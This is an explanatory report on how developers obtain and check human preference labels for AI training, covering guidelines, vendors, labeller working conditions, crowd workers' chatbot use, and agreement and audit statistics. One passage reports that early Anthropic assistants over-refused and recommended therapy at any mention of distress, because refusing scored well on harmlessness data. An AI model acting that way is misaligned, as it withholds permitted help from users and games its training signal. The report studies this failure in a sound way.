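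Academic projects continue to describe their methods. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports on a project in which people marked errors in generated text. The researchers settled their guidelines over several rounds, recruited workers on the platform Prolific, and gave them a qualification task before the main one. Such projects still use the older methods, but they recruit for different work and pay very different rates from a developer that hires surgeons. Little is known outside the companies about how well developers now select their professional labellers.

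### Turning a value into a decision

Labellers told to prefer "the better summary" must make a value judgement, and two careful people can disagree. A good guideline replaces part of that judgement with something a labeller can look for. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate the accuracy of some summaries from 1 to 7, and told them to give at most 5 if the summary contained anything, however small, that the original post did not mention. To apply this cap, labellers only have to find an unsupported statement, without deciding how much it matters.

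OpenAI gave labellers who compared summaries a list of six qualities, roughly in order of importance, starting with essence, clarity and accuracy, and told them that no fixed rule settled the trade-offs. One hard case was a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and had trouble with her bridal party. The first summary mentioned both problems but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The second was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. If OpenAI had listed accuracy first, some of the four would probably have switched without being any more skilled.

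For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI instructed labellers to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks. They could reverse that order if one response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be. For example, a complete plan for a museum visit with the wrong closing time for the café would rank above a correct but nearly empty answer. If the prompt concerned the dose of a drug and the more helpful answer got the dose slightly wrong, the correct answer would rank higher. Labellers still had to judge what counted as "much" and "slightly", so for borderline cases OpenAI told them to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

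Sometimes the developer is better off replacing a question. OpenAI at first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but found that this required too much speculation about how people would use the output. It switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Labellers can answer those more consistently, but a harm that no question covers may go unrecorded.

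Splitting a judgement into parts can raise agreement between labellers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking for one overall preference with asking separately which response was more helpful and which was safer. Labellers agreed on the overall preference 61.7% of the time, on helpfulness 69.0% and on safety 66.5%. With separate labels, the developer decides once, during training, how much helpfulness to give up for safety, instead of leaving each labeller to decide it differently on every item. That seems better, because the trade-off is a question of policy.

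No labelling guideline covers every case in advance. OpenAI's summarization team first gave the task to a small group and turned their questions into an FAQ. During the work on *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often wrote detailed comments on a finished task, and the labeller who had done it could reply. Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions when labellers found them confusing or when they proved inconsistent.

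*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) turns such revision into a loop, with a language model in place of the labeller. The model labels a set of documents whose correct labels are known, the researchers measure how well the two sets of labels agree, and the guideline is then revised. The loop stops when agreement reaches a chosen threshold or the latest revision fails to improve it. A developer that does this with people must also deal with labels made under the old wording, which stay in the dataset. Unless somebody relabels the affected items, the reward model will learn from two different rules.

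### Agreement on the wrong thing

A precise rule can produce high agreement and still be a bad rule. *Cicero* (2018), a study of labellers who argue with each other about their answers, used an official guideline for deciding whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. The guideline lets labellers infer that a national government official lives in that country, but not that a city government official lives in that city. Labellers who have learned the rule will give the same answers, even though most people would bet that the city official lives in the city.

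When workers tried to provoke Anthropic's early assistant into bad behaviour, Anthropic asked them to choose the more harmful of its two responses, so that they could explore its weaknesses fully. The labels taught the reward model what to avoid, but very little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. At an earlier stage of the project, many models answered any mention of distress by recommending therapy. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimising too much for harmlessness, and explain that refusing was the easiest way to score well on such data. They recommended that others ask for the better response instead, although in an early trial some workers found it confusing to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply.

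OpenAI had labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data for InstructGPT. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. It knew of the mismatch, and explained that using the evaluation order in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. A labeller who followed the training instructions perfectly could have rewarded an answer that labellers would mark down under the evaluation instructions.

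A developer cannot detect any of these problems from agreement rates. It has to look at the choices a rule produces and decide whether it wants them. Sometimes the rule is right. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the article's reference summary. They read the 20 cases, out of 143, where this preference was strongest and found that 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The labellers had applied the instructions correctly, and the reference summaries were poor.

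### Training with a pass mark

A written rule only helps if labellers understand it, so some projects test their understanding before they start on real items. Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) evaluated this approach in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, on the same sort of task as the question of who lived where. Their method, Gated Instruction, combined an interactive tutorial, corrections after practice mistakes and stricter screening. They used the labels to train a program that extracts facts from text. The program's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of true facts it finds, rose from 0.40 without crowd labels to 0.60 with them. Earlier attempts to use crowd labels for this task had brought only minimal improvement.

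The result suggests that many failures that looked like a lack of skill happened because people hadn't learned the guideline. However, Liu and colleagues credit the combination of teaching people and turning some away, so the result doesn't show how much each helped.

*CoRefi* (2020), a tool for marking which words in a text refer to the same thing, automates the training of labellers. Trainees who make a mistake see an explanation the researchers wrote in advance, and cannot continue until they give the right answer. This replaces much of the individual feedback, though the tool's makers still recommend some personal comments.

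Both tasks have a settled answer under the guideline. With preference labels, a pass mark measures agreement with the developer's taste, so it excludes labellers who honestly disagree as well as those who make mistakes. That is appropriate when the developer wants to apply its own policy, such as which requests a model should refuse. A developer that wants to know what users prefer would lose some of the information it is paying for.

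### Whether experts solve the problem

Developers now pay for experts partly hoping they will make fewer mistakes. Experts surely do make fewer on questions that non-experts cannot answer, but the evidence does not support treating an expert's label as correct.

The researchers were the closest thing to experts on OpenAI's summaries, since the stated aim was to produce summaries they judged to be good. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion evidently improved consistency more than expertise alone did, though some of the agreement may have come from one researcher deferring to another.

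Two audits from 2026 concern harder material. Both examined evaluation data, which developers use to measure finished models, so their error rates are not error rates for alignment labels. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that professional software developers had checked for OpenAI. In February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because models are more likely to fail faulty problems. But even if all the unaudited problems were sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

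FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch announced a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. An error doesn't necessarily make a problem useless, so this figure may overstate the damage.

Such material is easy to get wrong because the author has to get the wording, the answer and the way of checking it all right. The author also knows what the problem is supposed to mean, and so may not notice that it can mean something else. A preference label is much simpler, and a similar share of mistakes there would have different causes. Rubrics are a closer parallel, since a badly worded line in a legal rubric would cause good memos to lose marks, just as a faulty test in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs. Before training on a rubric,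 a developer could ask a second expert to write a good answer without seeing the rubric, and then check which lines that answer fails.

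## Vendors, reviewers and work passed on to others

A developer that buys labels from a vendor hands over most of the work of choosing, training and supervising labellers. The developer may still write the instructions and set the pass mark for the labeller test, but the vendor decides who takes the test, who answers labellers' questions and who loses access to the work.

A vendor finds people quickly and takes them back when the project ends. The Nation (2025) describes how GlobalLogic, a vendor to Google, began with 25 "super raters" for Google's AI products. Within months it was hiring up to 20 people a week, and then it used staffing agencies to find more. A developer that needs 400 labellers for only six weeks would find it awkward to employ them itself. A vendor can move them to another client or stop giving them tasks.

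### The vendor's incentives

Developers can count labels and check delivery dates much more easily than they can measure quality, so contracts tend to reward volume and speed. Suppose a developer pays $2 per label. Careful labels cost the vendor $1.20 each and 10% are wrong, while hurried ones cost $0.60 and 30% are wrong. The developer audits one label in 20 and fines the vendor for each wrong one it finds. Hurried work saves the vendor $60 on every 100 labels, and the developer finds only one more wrong label on average. Careful work would be more profitable only if the fine exceeded $60, thirty times the price of a label.

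The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why buyers need bigger threats, such as rejecting a whole batch or taking the next contract elsewhere. These threats work to some extent because vendors want repeat business. They work better if the buyer can compare vendors, for instance by sending the same items to two of them and auditing both sets without knowing which vendor produced which. Differences between vendors can be large, as Meta found with Llama 2.

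The vendor also has information about label quality that would help the developer. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which draws on a Business Insider investigation from June 2025, describes spreadsheets in which Scale AI marked workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". A developer with such a list could recheck the suspect labels or give them less weight. But the vendor has little reason to share evidence that work it billed for was poor.

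Vendors can in turn use outside contractors. GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while later recruits hired through contractors earned $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Lower pay doesn't prove that the later labels were worse, but each extra company takes a share of the price and adds a step between a labeller with a question and someone who can answer it.

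A client may want the kind of secrecy that the Remotasks labellers worked under, because the instructions can reveal what the client is building. But secrecy makes some items hard to judge. If a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, a blunt figure may be a good answer in a tool for pharmacists but a poor one in an app for teenagers. A labeller who doesn't know which product the model is for has to guess, and colleagues who don't know either may all guess the same way.

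### Layered review

Vendors try to catch bad labels by having some workers check others. A layered system might work like this:

1. A labeller submits a label, and software sends back anything plainly unusable, such as an empty explanation.
2. A reviewer reads the item and the label, then accepts the label, corrects it or returns it.
3. A senior reviewer judges a sample of those items again.
4. The vendor delivers the batch, and the developer audits a smaller sample before accepting it.

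Each layer of review helps if its mistakes are independent of those below. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a reviewer who reads them all and catches 60% of the errors leaves 80, and a second reviewer who does equally well leaves 32. But if half of the original errors come from a preference for confident answers that both reviewers share, neither will see those 100 labels as mistakes. That leaves 116 errors after both reviews, and a third reviewer with the same preference would barely reduce the number.

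Reviewers may also favour the label they are shown. Wu's participants readily defended choices they had never made, so a reviewer could easily find reasons for another labeller's choice. The vendor can avoid this by hiding the label until the reviewer has judged the item, but then each review takes about as long as labelling the item from scratch.

The reviewer's work needs checking too, and so does the work of whoever checks it, but cost limits the number of layers. The last person in the chain also has no answer key. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 labels out of 10,000, a senior reviewer checks 100 of those decisions, and the developer checks ten of the senior reviewer's. The developer's check is cheap, but the sample is very small. A senior reviewer who gets one decision in ten wrong would still have a 35% chance of having no mistakes among those ten.

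Paying reviewers by the item gives them more reason to approve labels without checking them, because approval takes one click, whereas rejection may mean writing an explanation and defending it on appeal. If 90% of labels are right, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the correct decision 90% of the time. Paying for each error found encourages reviewers to reject correct labels instead, because they can nearly always think of some reason to prefer the other response. Vendors publish little about how they pay reviewers, so these are predictions from the incentives, not observed behaviour.

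Accounts from reviewed workers are also scarce. One appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by AWU-CWA (a union of staff at Google's parent company) and the advocacy group TechEquity. A former worker with expertise in business on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described being marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise. Managers recommended doing more good tasks to raise the average score instead of spending time on appeals. If this was common, experts would have learned to write what non-experts accept, and agreement between labellers and reviewers could have risen while the labels got worse.

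### Shared accounts and hidden subcontracting

Vendors link test scores and review results to an account, but they may not know who is using it. The account holder may share it with a relative, sell it, or pay someone else a lower rate to do the tasks. The holder's test score then doesn't measure the skill of the person labelling. When a staffing agency openly supplies the labellers, however, the vendor can test them.

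One person may also control several accounts, which makes labels look more reliable than they are. If five independent labellers each have a 74% chance of choosing the better response, their majority is right about 89% of the time. If one person answers through three of the five accounts, that person decides every vote, so the majority is right only 74% of the time.

Direct evidence of account trading in alignment work is hard to find, but studies of online surveys have found some indirect signs. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two platforms where people do small paid tasks. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, compared with none on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found that participants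 whose typing suggested outsourced answers were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else in the study. Neither pattern proves that one person used several accounts, since flatmates with their own accounts would also share an internet address.

### Labellers who let a chatbot answer

A labeller can also pass the work to a chatbot. Doing this to save effort is shirking, but the resulting errors can be systematic. When 30 labellers paste the same two answers into the same chatbot, the developer sees what looks like strong agreement among 30 people, though the labels all come from one model. The developer has also paid 30 people for labels it could have got directly from the model for much less.

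Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of how often crowd workers used language models to do their tasks. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words, and collected 46 usable summaries from 44 people. An off-the-shelf detector had caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own on human summaries from an earlier study and new ones from ChatGPT. It classified 46% of the workers' summaries as synthetic, or 33% when only near-certain cases were counted. Because the sample was so small, the margins of error around the two estimates span 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the results some support, as the detector classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

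In a follow-up the next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same sort of task to 168 people on Prolific and got a similar estimate. The studies from 2025 used surveys instead. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* looked for pasted text and for answers much longer than the recorded typing could explain. Xu and Malkin flagged people who both copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted into every open question, or who admitted using a chatbot. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a 2026 preprint that examined about 4,800 survey responses.

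| Study | Data collected | Platform and task | Share suspected of chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Prolific, psychology studies | about 9% |
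| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific, privacy survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, privacy survey | 84% |
| Preprint described by Retraction Watch | published 2026 | Online surveys | under 1% overall, about 16% on Mechanical Turk |

The lower figures for Prolific in 2025 don't show that its users gave up chatbots. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious and suits a chatbot well, while answering Xu and Malkin's survey about feelings towards drones takes little effort. Their 8% is also only four people out of 50. Prolific, which has a commercial interest in a low number, funded the preprint. The large gap between the two recent figures for Mechanical Turk is probably partly due to differences in what each study counted as chatbot use.

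Stanford GSB describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used chatbots in some of their survey work. The share using one in any particular survey could still be below a tenth.

No vendor or developer appears to have published a comparable figure for alignment labels. The temptation to use a chatbot is presumably strong, since it can read two long answers in seconds. A lawyer paid $400 an hour has more to lose if caught than a survey participant paid $15, but also gains more from each hour saved.

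### Preventing and detecting chatbot use

Asking people not to use chatbots helps a little if the request is explicit. The Prolific follow-up's second experiment, with 720 people, combined different requests with different obstacles. Directly asking people not to use chatbots and showing the text as an image to prevent copying cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking people to write "in your own words" had no clear effect. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid AI.

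Obstacles to chatbot use can also make answers worse. People who can't paste don't necessarily think about the question instead. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses were useless, such as "yes" to an open question. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and some seem to have switched off the tracking code.

Keystroke records are the best evidence in these studies, but they fail if someone retypes an answer or reads it from a phone. Admissions catch fewer people. On Prolific, none of Xu and Malkin's participants admitted using a chatbot, and in the 2023 follow-up only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of use did. Completion time didn't help either, since Xu and Malkin's suspected users took no less time than the others. A simple comprehension question was surprisingly useful. Suspected users answered it correctly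 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else, although the chatbots the researchers tried all got it right. Apparently some people used a chatbot for the writing and then clicked carelessly through the rest.

Preference labels are harder to check for chatbot use than written survey answers because a click has no writing style. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) look for agreement between labellers that a chatbot's answers do not explain. The developer gets a chatbot's answer to each item and groups the items by that answer. Suppose that, among items where the chatbot chooses A, careful labellers all choose A on the same 70% and B on the rest. Two careful labellers match 100% of the time on the same item, but one's answer to one item matches the other's answer to a different item in the group 58% of the time by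 chance (0.7² + 0.3²). The score is the difference, 0.42. A labeller who copies the chatbot always answers A in this group, which matches a careful labeller 70% of the time in both comparisons, so the copier scores zero.

Real labellers agree much less consistently. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, after replacing some of the labellers with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. A randomly chosen real labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for older methods. The developer has to guess roughly which chatbot people are using, because the method works less well when its own answers come from a different model. The method could also miss someone who reads the items and blends their own view with the chatbot's.

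Any test for chatbot use will wrongly flag some honest labellers. If 80 of 1,000 labellers use a chatbot, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest, it flags 64 users and 46 honest labellers. If the vendor bans everyone flagged, about 42% of those banned are honest. According to TechRepublic, Scale AI's spreadsheets listed some workers as "mistakenly banned".

People also submit careless work without chatbots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman argues that most bad survey data comes from inattentive people. His studies ran from 2018 to 2023, so most of them predate the chatbots that such people can now use.

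### Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed public account of these failures in AI training concerns "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with specialists. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents and interviewed former contractors. The documents, which cover March 2023 to April 2024, describe contributors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many of these contributors got paid, that nobody verified degrees, and that some banned workers returned by using a VPN to disguise their location. A former manager whose team reviewed the work recalled another department assigning 800 spammers at once. Scale AI advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a general-purpose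 detector of AI text.

A spokesperson for Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This reply mainly disputes how much spam reached Google, rather than how much contributors submitted. TechRepublic's account of the spreadsheets, from a separate investigation, also indicates that Scale AI knew of cheating. The programme therefore probably attracted a lot of spam that reviewers struggled to keep up with. People outside the two companies do not know how much of the spam Google trained on or whether it changed any model.

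### Working conditions as a cause of error

Even careful labellers make mistakes when they have too little time. A 2025 blog post, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's interview with a GlobalLogic worker whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes two or three minutes, so nearly all of the lost time must have come from checking and thinking. With less time to check, raters are most likely to miss the faults that take longest to find, such as a false citation in a fluent answer.

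The broadest evidence on US conditions is the study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. They recruited through social media and worker networks, and the respondents named 28 vendors. Among them:

- 14% said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.
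- 69% had to meet estimated times for tasks, and more than half of those said that the times were often too short for accurate work.
- 46% said that they received tasks they were not adequately trained for several times a week or more. The study's headline figure of 87% also includes people to whom this happened only occasionally.
- 31% had experienced a suspension, usually without pay.

Some of the interviews show how time limits lead to bad labels. A worker at Telus, another vendor, described having five paid minutes to decide whether a video that might last three hours broke any rules. A worker in that position can skim the video or work unpaid. Former Outlier workers described tasks that expired when the timer ran out and paid nothing, which penalises workers who stop to check a doubtful claim. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip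 items beyond their expertise and asked them to rate the parts they understood.

More recent testimony from better-educated workers is similar. In 2026 the news site bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who had graded outputs for a leading AI developer through a vendor. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she could lose her pay for work that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines. bianet also reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle allegations that included unpaid waiting time.

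Testimony like this can show that a practice exists and how it affects the work, and several people at different vendors describe similar time limits. But testimony is poor evidence of how common the practice is, because people with grievances are more likely to answer a survey that circulates through worker networks. In the American survey, 45% of respondents had no other job, while in a European study described by WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, only about 8% of data workers depended on the work as their main income.

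No one compared these workers' labels with labels from people who had more time or clearer standards. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. The Gated Instruction result makes it plausible that teaching has a large effect, but it doesn't confirm that figure. A developer could measure the effect of time pressure by giving randomly chosen labellers twice as long on the same items and auditing both groups without knowing which was which. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim that harsh conditions lead to bad labels is supported by a convincing mechanism and consistent stories, but not by a measured error rate.

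## Checking labels when there is no answer key

To calculate an error rate, a developer has to compare labels with correct answers, which it usually doesn't have for preference labels. The finished model is little help in judging one labeller, because, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), training mixes that person's labels with other people's and with data from AI systems. Developers therefore rely on indirect checks, mainly these four:

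| Check | What the developer compares | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labellers | Different labellers' answers to the same item | Extra labels on shared items |
| Hidden test questions | A labeller's answer and one the developer already knows | Finding items with certain answers |
| Audit | A finished label and a trusted person's judgement | Expert time |
| Self-consistency check | A labeller's first and second answers to the same item | Repeated labels |

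### Agreement between labellers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same answer. It is hard to interpret, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, p_e, is how often the two labellers would match by chance if each gave each answer as often as they do now but ignored the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

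Suppose two labellers judge 100 pairs and agree on 80. One chose response A on 60 pairs and the other on 70. By chance, both would choose A on 42% of pairs (0.6 × 0.7) and both would choose B on 12% (0.4 × 0.3), so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. If two labellers each mark a random 5% of responses as unsafe, they agree on 90.5% of responses, but kappa is 0. In *PairPref* (2026), a study of when a model should use what it remembers about a user, two labellers agreed on all 400 judgements of one type, and kappa was undefined. Both had given the same answer every time, so expected agreement was 100% and the formula divided by zero. This result doesn't show whether they would agree on a case that needed a different answer.

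Kappa for preference labels is often around 0.4. In the research-report study described earlier, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, that gives a kappa of 0.428, which matches the study's reported Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers. Kappa was higher on law and regulation (0.503) than on the arts (0.348).

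The study treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well any model could predict these preferences. That seems too low. If every pair were equally clear, 71.4% agreement would mean that about 83% of experts preferred the same response. A model that always picked that response would match about 83% of the labels.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course relabel 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, with two people per comparison. The two gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time, for a kappa of 0.40. Leaving out the items with the largest disagreements raised kappa to 0.64, and the researchers concluded that the remaining data was of high quality. But the increase is not evidence of quality, because removing the largest disagreements raises kappa even when people answer at random.

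Kappa measures reliability, which is how far a second labeller would reproduce the first one's answers, not whether those answers are correct. Suppose labellers working independently choose the better response 90% of the time. Two of them agree on 82% of items, and kappa is 0.64 if the labels A and B are equally common. Now suppose a fifth of the items contain a confident false claim, and on those items 90% of labellers choose the worse response. Agreement is still 82% and kappa is still 0.64, but the share of correct labels has fallen from 90% to 74%.

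Labellers can agree with one another and still be wrong, so high agreement between language models needs careful interpretation. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, models agreed with one another on more than 90% of preference judgements, while people agreed on nearly 80%. *TaP* treats this as a sign that the models' labels are reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that models agreed more than people did, but suspected that this reflected a shared bias and a lack of diversity.

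Low agreement doesn't prove carelessness, because careful people can want different things. *PhyGround* (2026), which had people rate generated videos, removed a rater only when several warning signs appeared together: disagreeing with other raters, giving scores that hardly varied, giving a video the same score on every question, and not playing the videos. This rule still excluded 107 of 459 raters.

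### Hidden test questions

A hidden test question is an item whose answer the developer already knows, mixed unmarked into ordinary work. In *DialCrowd 2.0*, Huynh, Chiang and colleagues (2022) describe such questions as the most common way to filter out poor crowd work.

Many test questions are very easy. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which collected preferences between answers about long videos, made 10% of its items trivial and discarded all ratings from anyone who failed the check. A rule like that can be harsh in a long job. A careful labeller who gets 2% of trivial questions wrong has an 18% chance of missing at least one out of ten such questions, and the developer then discards all their good labels.

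Some test questions need no expert to supply the answer. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs were the same response twice. Anyone who rated these as different hadn't looked properly. But a rater who passes this check may still be poor at judging how similar two different responses are.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good test question has an answer that is certain and looks like the rest of the work. If careful people would split evenly between two responses, a labeller's choice is no evidence of effort. One unsuitable question in the paper has two similar answers about the history of the bed. If labellers can recognise test questions, they can choose to be careful only on those.

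Liu, Cai and colleagues find suitable questions by running an existing reward model over the pairs awaiting labels. The model estimates the probability that people would prefer each response, and the developer keeps the pairs where that probability is furthest from 50%. The researchers tried this on six preference datasets. For most of them, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%.

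They suggest that experts then check the selected questions, which looks necessary. If 5% of the stored answers were wrong, a set of 20 test questions would have a 64% chance of including at least one wrong answer, which would count against careful labellers.

The researchers compared these questions with explicit instructions in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were test questions. For 45 people, the test questions were ordinary pairs on which the reward model was almost certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. The task description said that a bonus depended on an attention check.

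With ordinary-looking test questions, people who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for people who missed at least one. With explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions were therefore better at distinguishing good labellers from poor ones, with an accuracy gap of about 11 percentage points between the two groups instead of 7.

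That difference is too small to be strong evidence. Even if half the people in each group had failed, the four-point difference would have a standard error of about five points. One of the explicit instructions also conflicted with the task of picking the safer response, because it told people to select a response that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media. Someone who read both responses carefully and picked the safer one would have failed. The case for ordinary-looking questions rests more on the argument than on this experiment.

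Choosing questions by a reward model's certainty also favours easy pairs. A labeller who skims may get these right and still do badly on close ones. If the reward model has learned to favour longer responses, it may be most certain when one response is much longer, and a labeller who always picks the longer one will pass. The developer can counter this by including pairs where experts agree the shorter response is better. The developer also needs enough questions that labellers don't learn to recognise them, and Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest a few dozen to a hundred.

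### Showing labellers the right answer

A hidden test question only checks labellers' work, but showing them the correct answer afterwards also trains them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* with Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs.

The researchers used 140 photographs with between 1 and 14 faces each. They scored each box by how closely it overlapped the correct one, gave missed faces a zero, and averaged the results. Workers without test questions scored 73.7 out of 100. When workers got a test question with feedback after about every four tasks, the score rose to 75.5. Four other methods, such as splitting a photograph into smaller tasks, did no better than the original arrangement.

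Giving all the test questions at the start produced the same average quality as spreading them throughout the work, but quality declined as people did more tasks, whereas it held steady when the tests continued. The best version, which scored 79.3, gave frequent tests early on and then one in every 20 tasks, and it showed workers their running scores. A worker who failed a test got another one immediately, and three failures in a row could end their access to the work. This version also paid bonuses, although bonuses did no better than warnings in a separate comparison.

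Because the final version combined all these changes, the extra gain can't be credited to feedback alone. Some of it may have come from careless workers leaving. Hettiachchi and colleagues saw many workers quit after a few tasks in the versions with visible tests, and welcomed this.

Preferences often have no right answer, unlike boxes drawn around faces, so feedback on preference labels would teach labellers the developer's taste. A pass mark has the same drawback when the developer wants to learn what users like. Showing labellers the stored answers lets them object when one is wrong, but it also reveals which items were tests. Labellers can then tell others, so the developer has to keep finding new test items.

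### Expert audits

In an audit, a trusted person re-judges a sample of finished labels. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, write that people mostly choose the sample size without justification and that it is usually rather small.

Small audits give only rough estimates of the error rate. If about 10% of labels are wrong, an audit of 100 labels estimates the error rate to within about six percentage points, with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to two points takes about 860 labels.

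Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling when the developer only needs to decide whether to accept a batch. The developer fixes in advance how many labels to inspect and how many errors to allow. This decision is simpler than estimating the error rate, so the sample can be up to half the size with the same statistical guarantees.

*MultiWorldBench* (2026), another project on generated videos, used a rule of this type. It inspected a random 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, someone else relabelled the whole batch. In a batch of 100 labels, three errors among the 20 inspected would be enough for rejection. A batch of that size with five wrong labels would fail about 5% of the time, which seems acceptable, but one with 20 wrong labels would pass about 18% of the time.

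A language model can help auditors choose which labellers to review. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), labellers had to explain every choice, and a model scored how specific each explanation was. People then reviewed the labellers who had many low-scoring explanations and removed all the work of those whose work they confirmed was poor. This method covers every label at little cost, but it checks the explanation instead of the choice, and a labeller can ask a chatbot to write a specific explanation.

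These calculations count every mismatch with the auditor as an error, but with preference labels it may be a difference of taste.

### How many items an audit needs

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a simple model of this problem. A labeller labels a share h of items carefully and guesses on the rest. The developer wants to estimate h but sees only the answers.

On a guessed item, the labeller matches the expert half the time. On a careful item, the chance of a match is on average (1 + c)/2, where c measures how clear-cut the items are and how far the labeller's and expert's preferences align. Combining the two gives:

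$$P(\text{match with expert}) = (1-h)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + h\cdot\frac{1+c}{2} = \frac{1+ch}{2}$$

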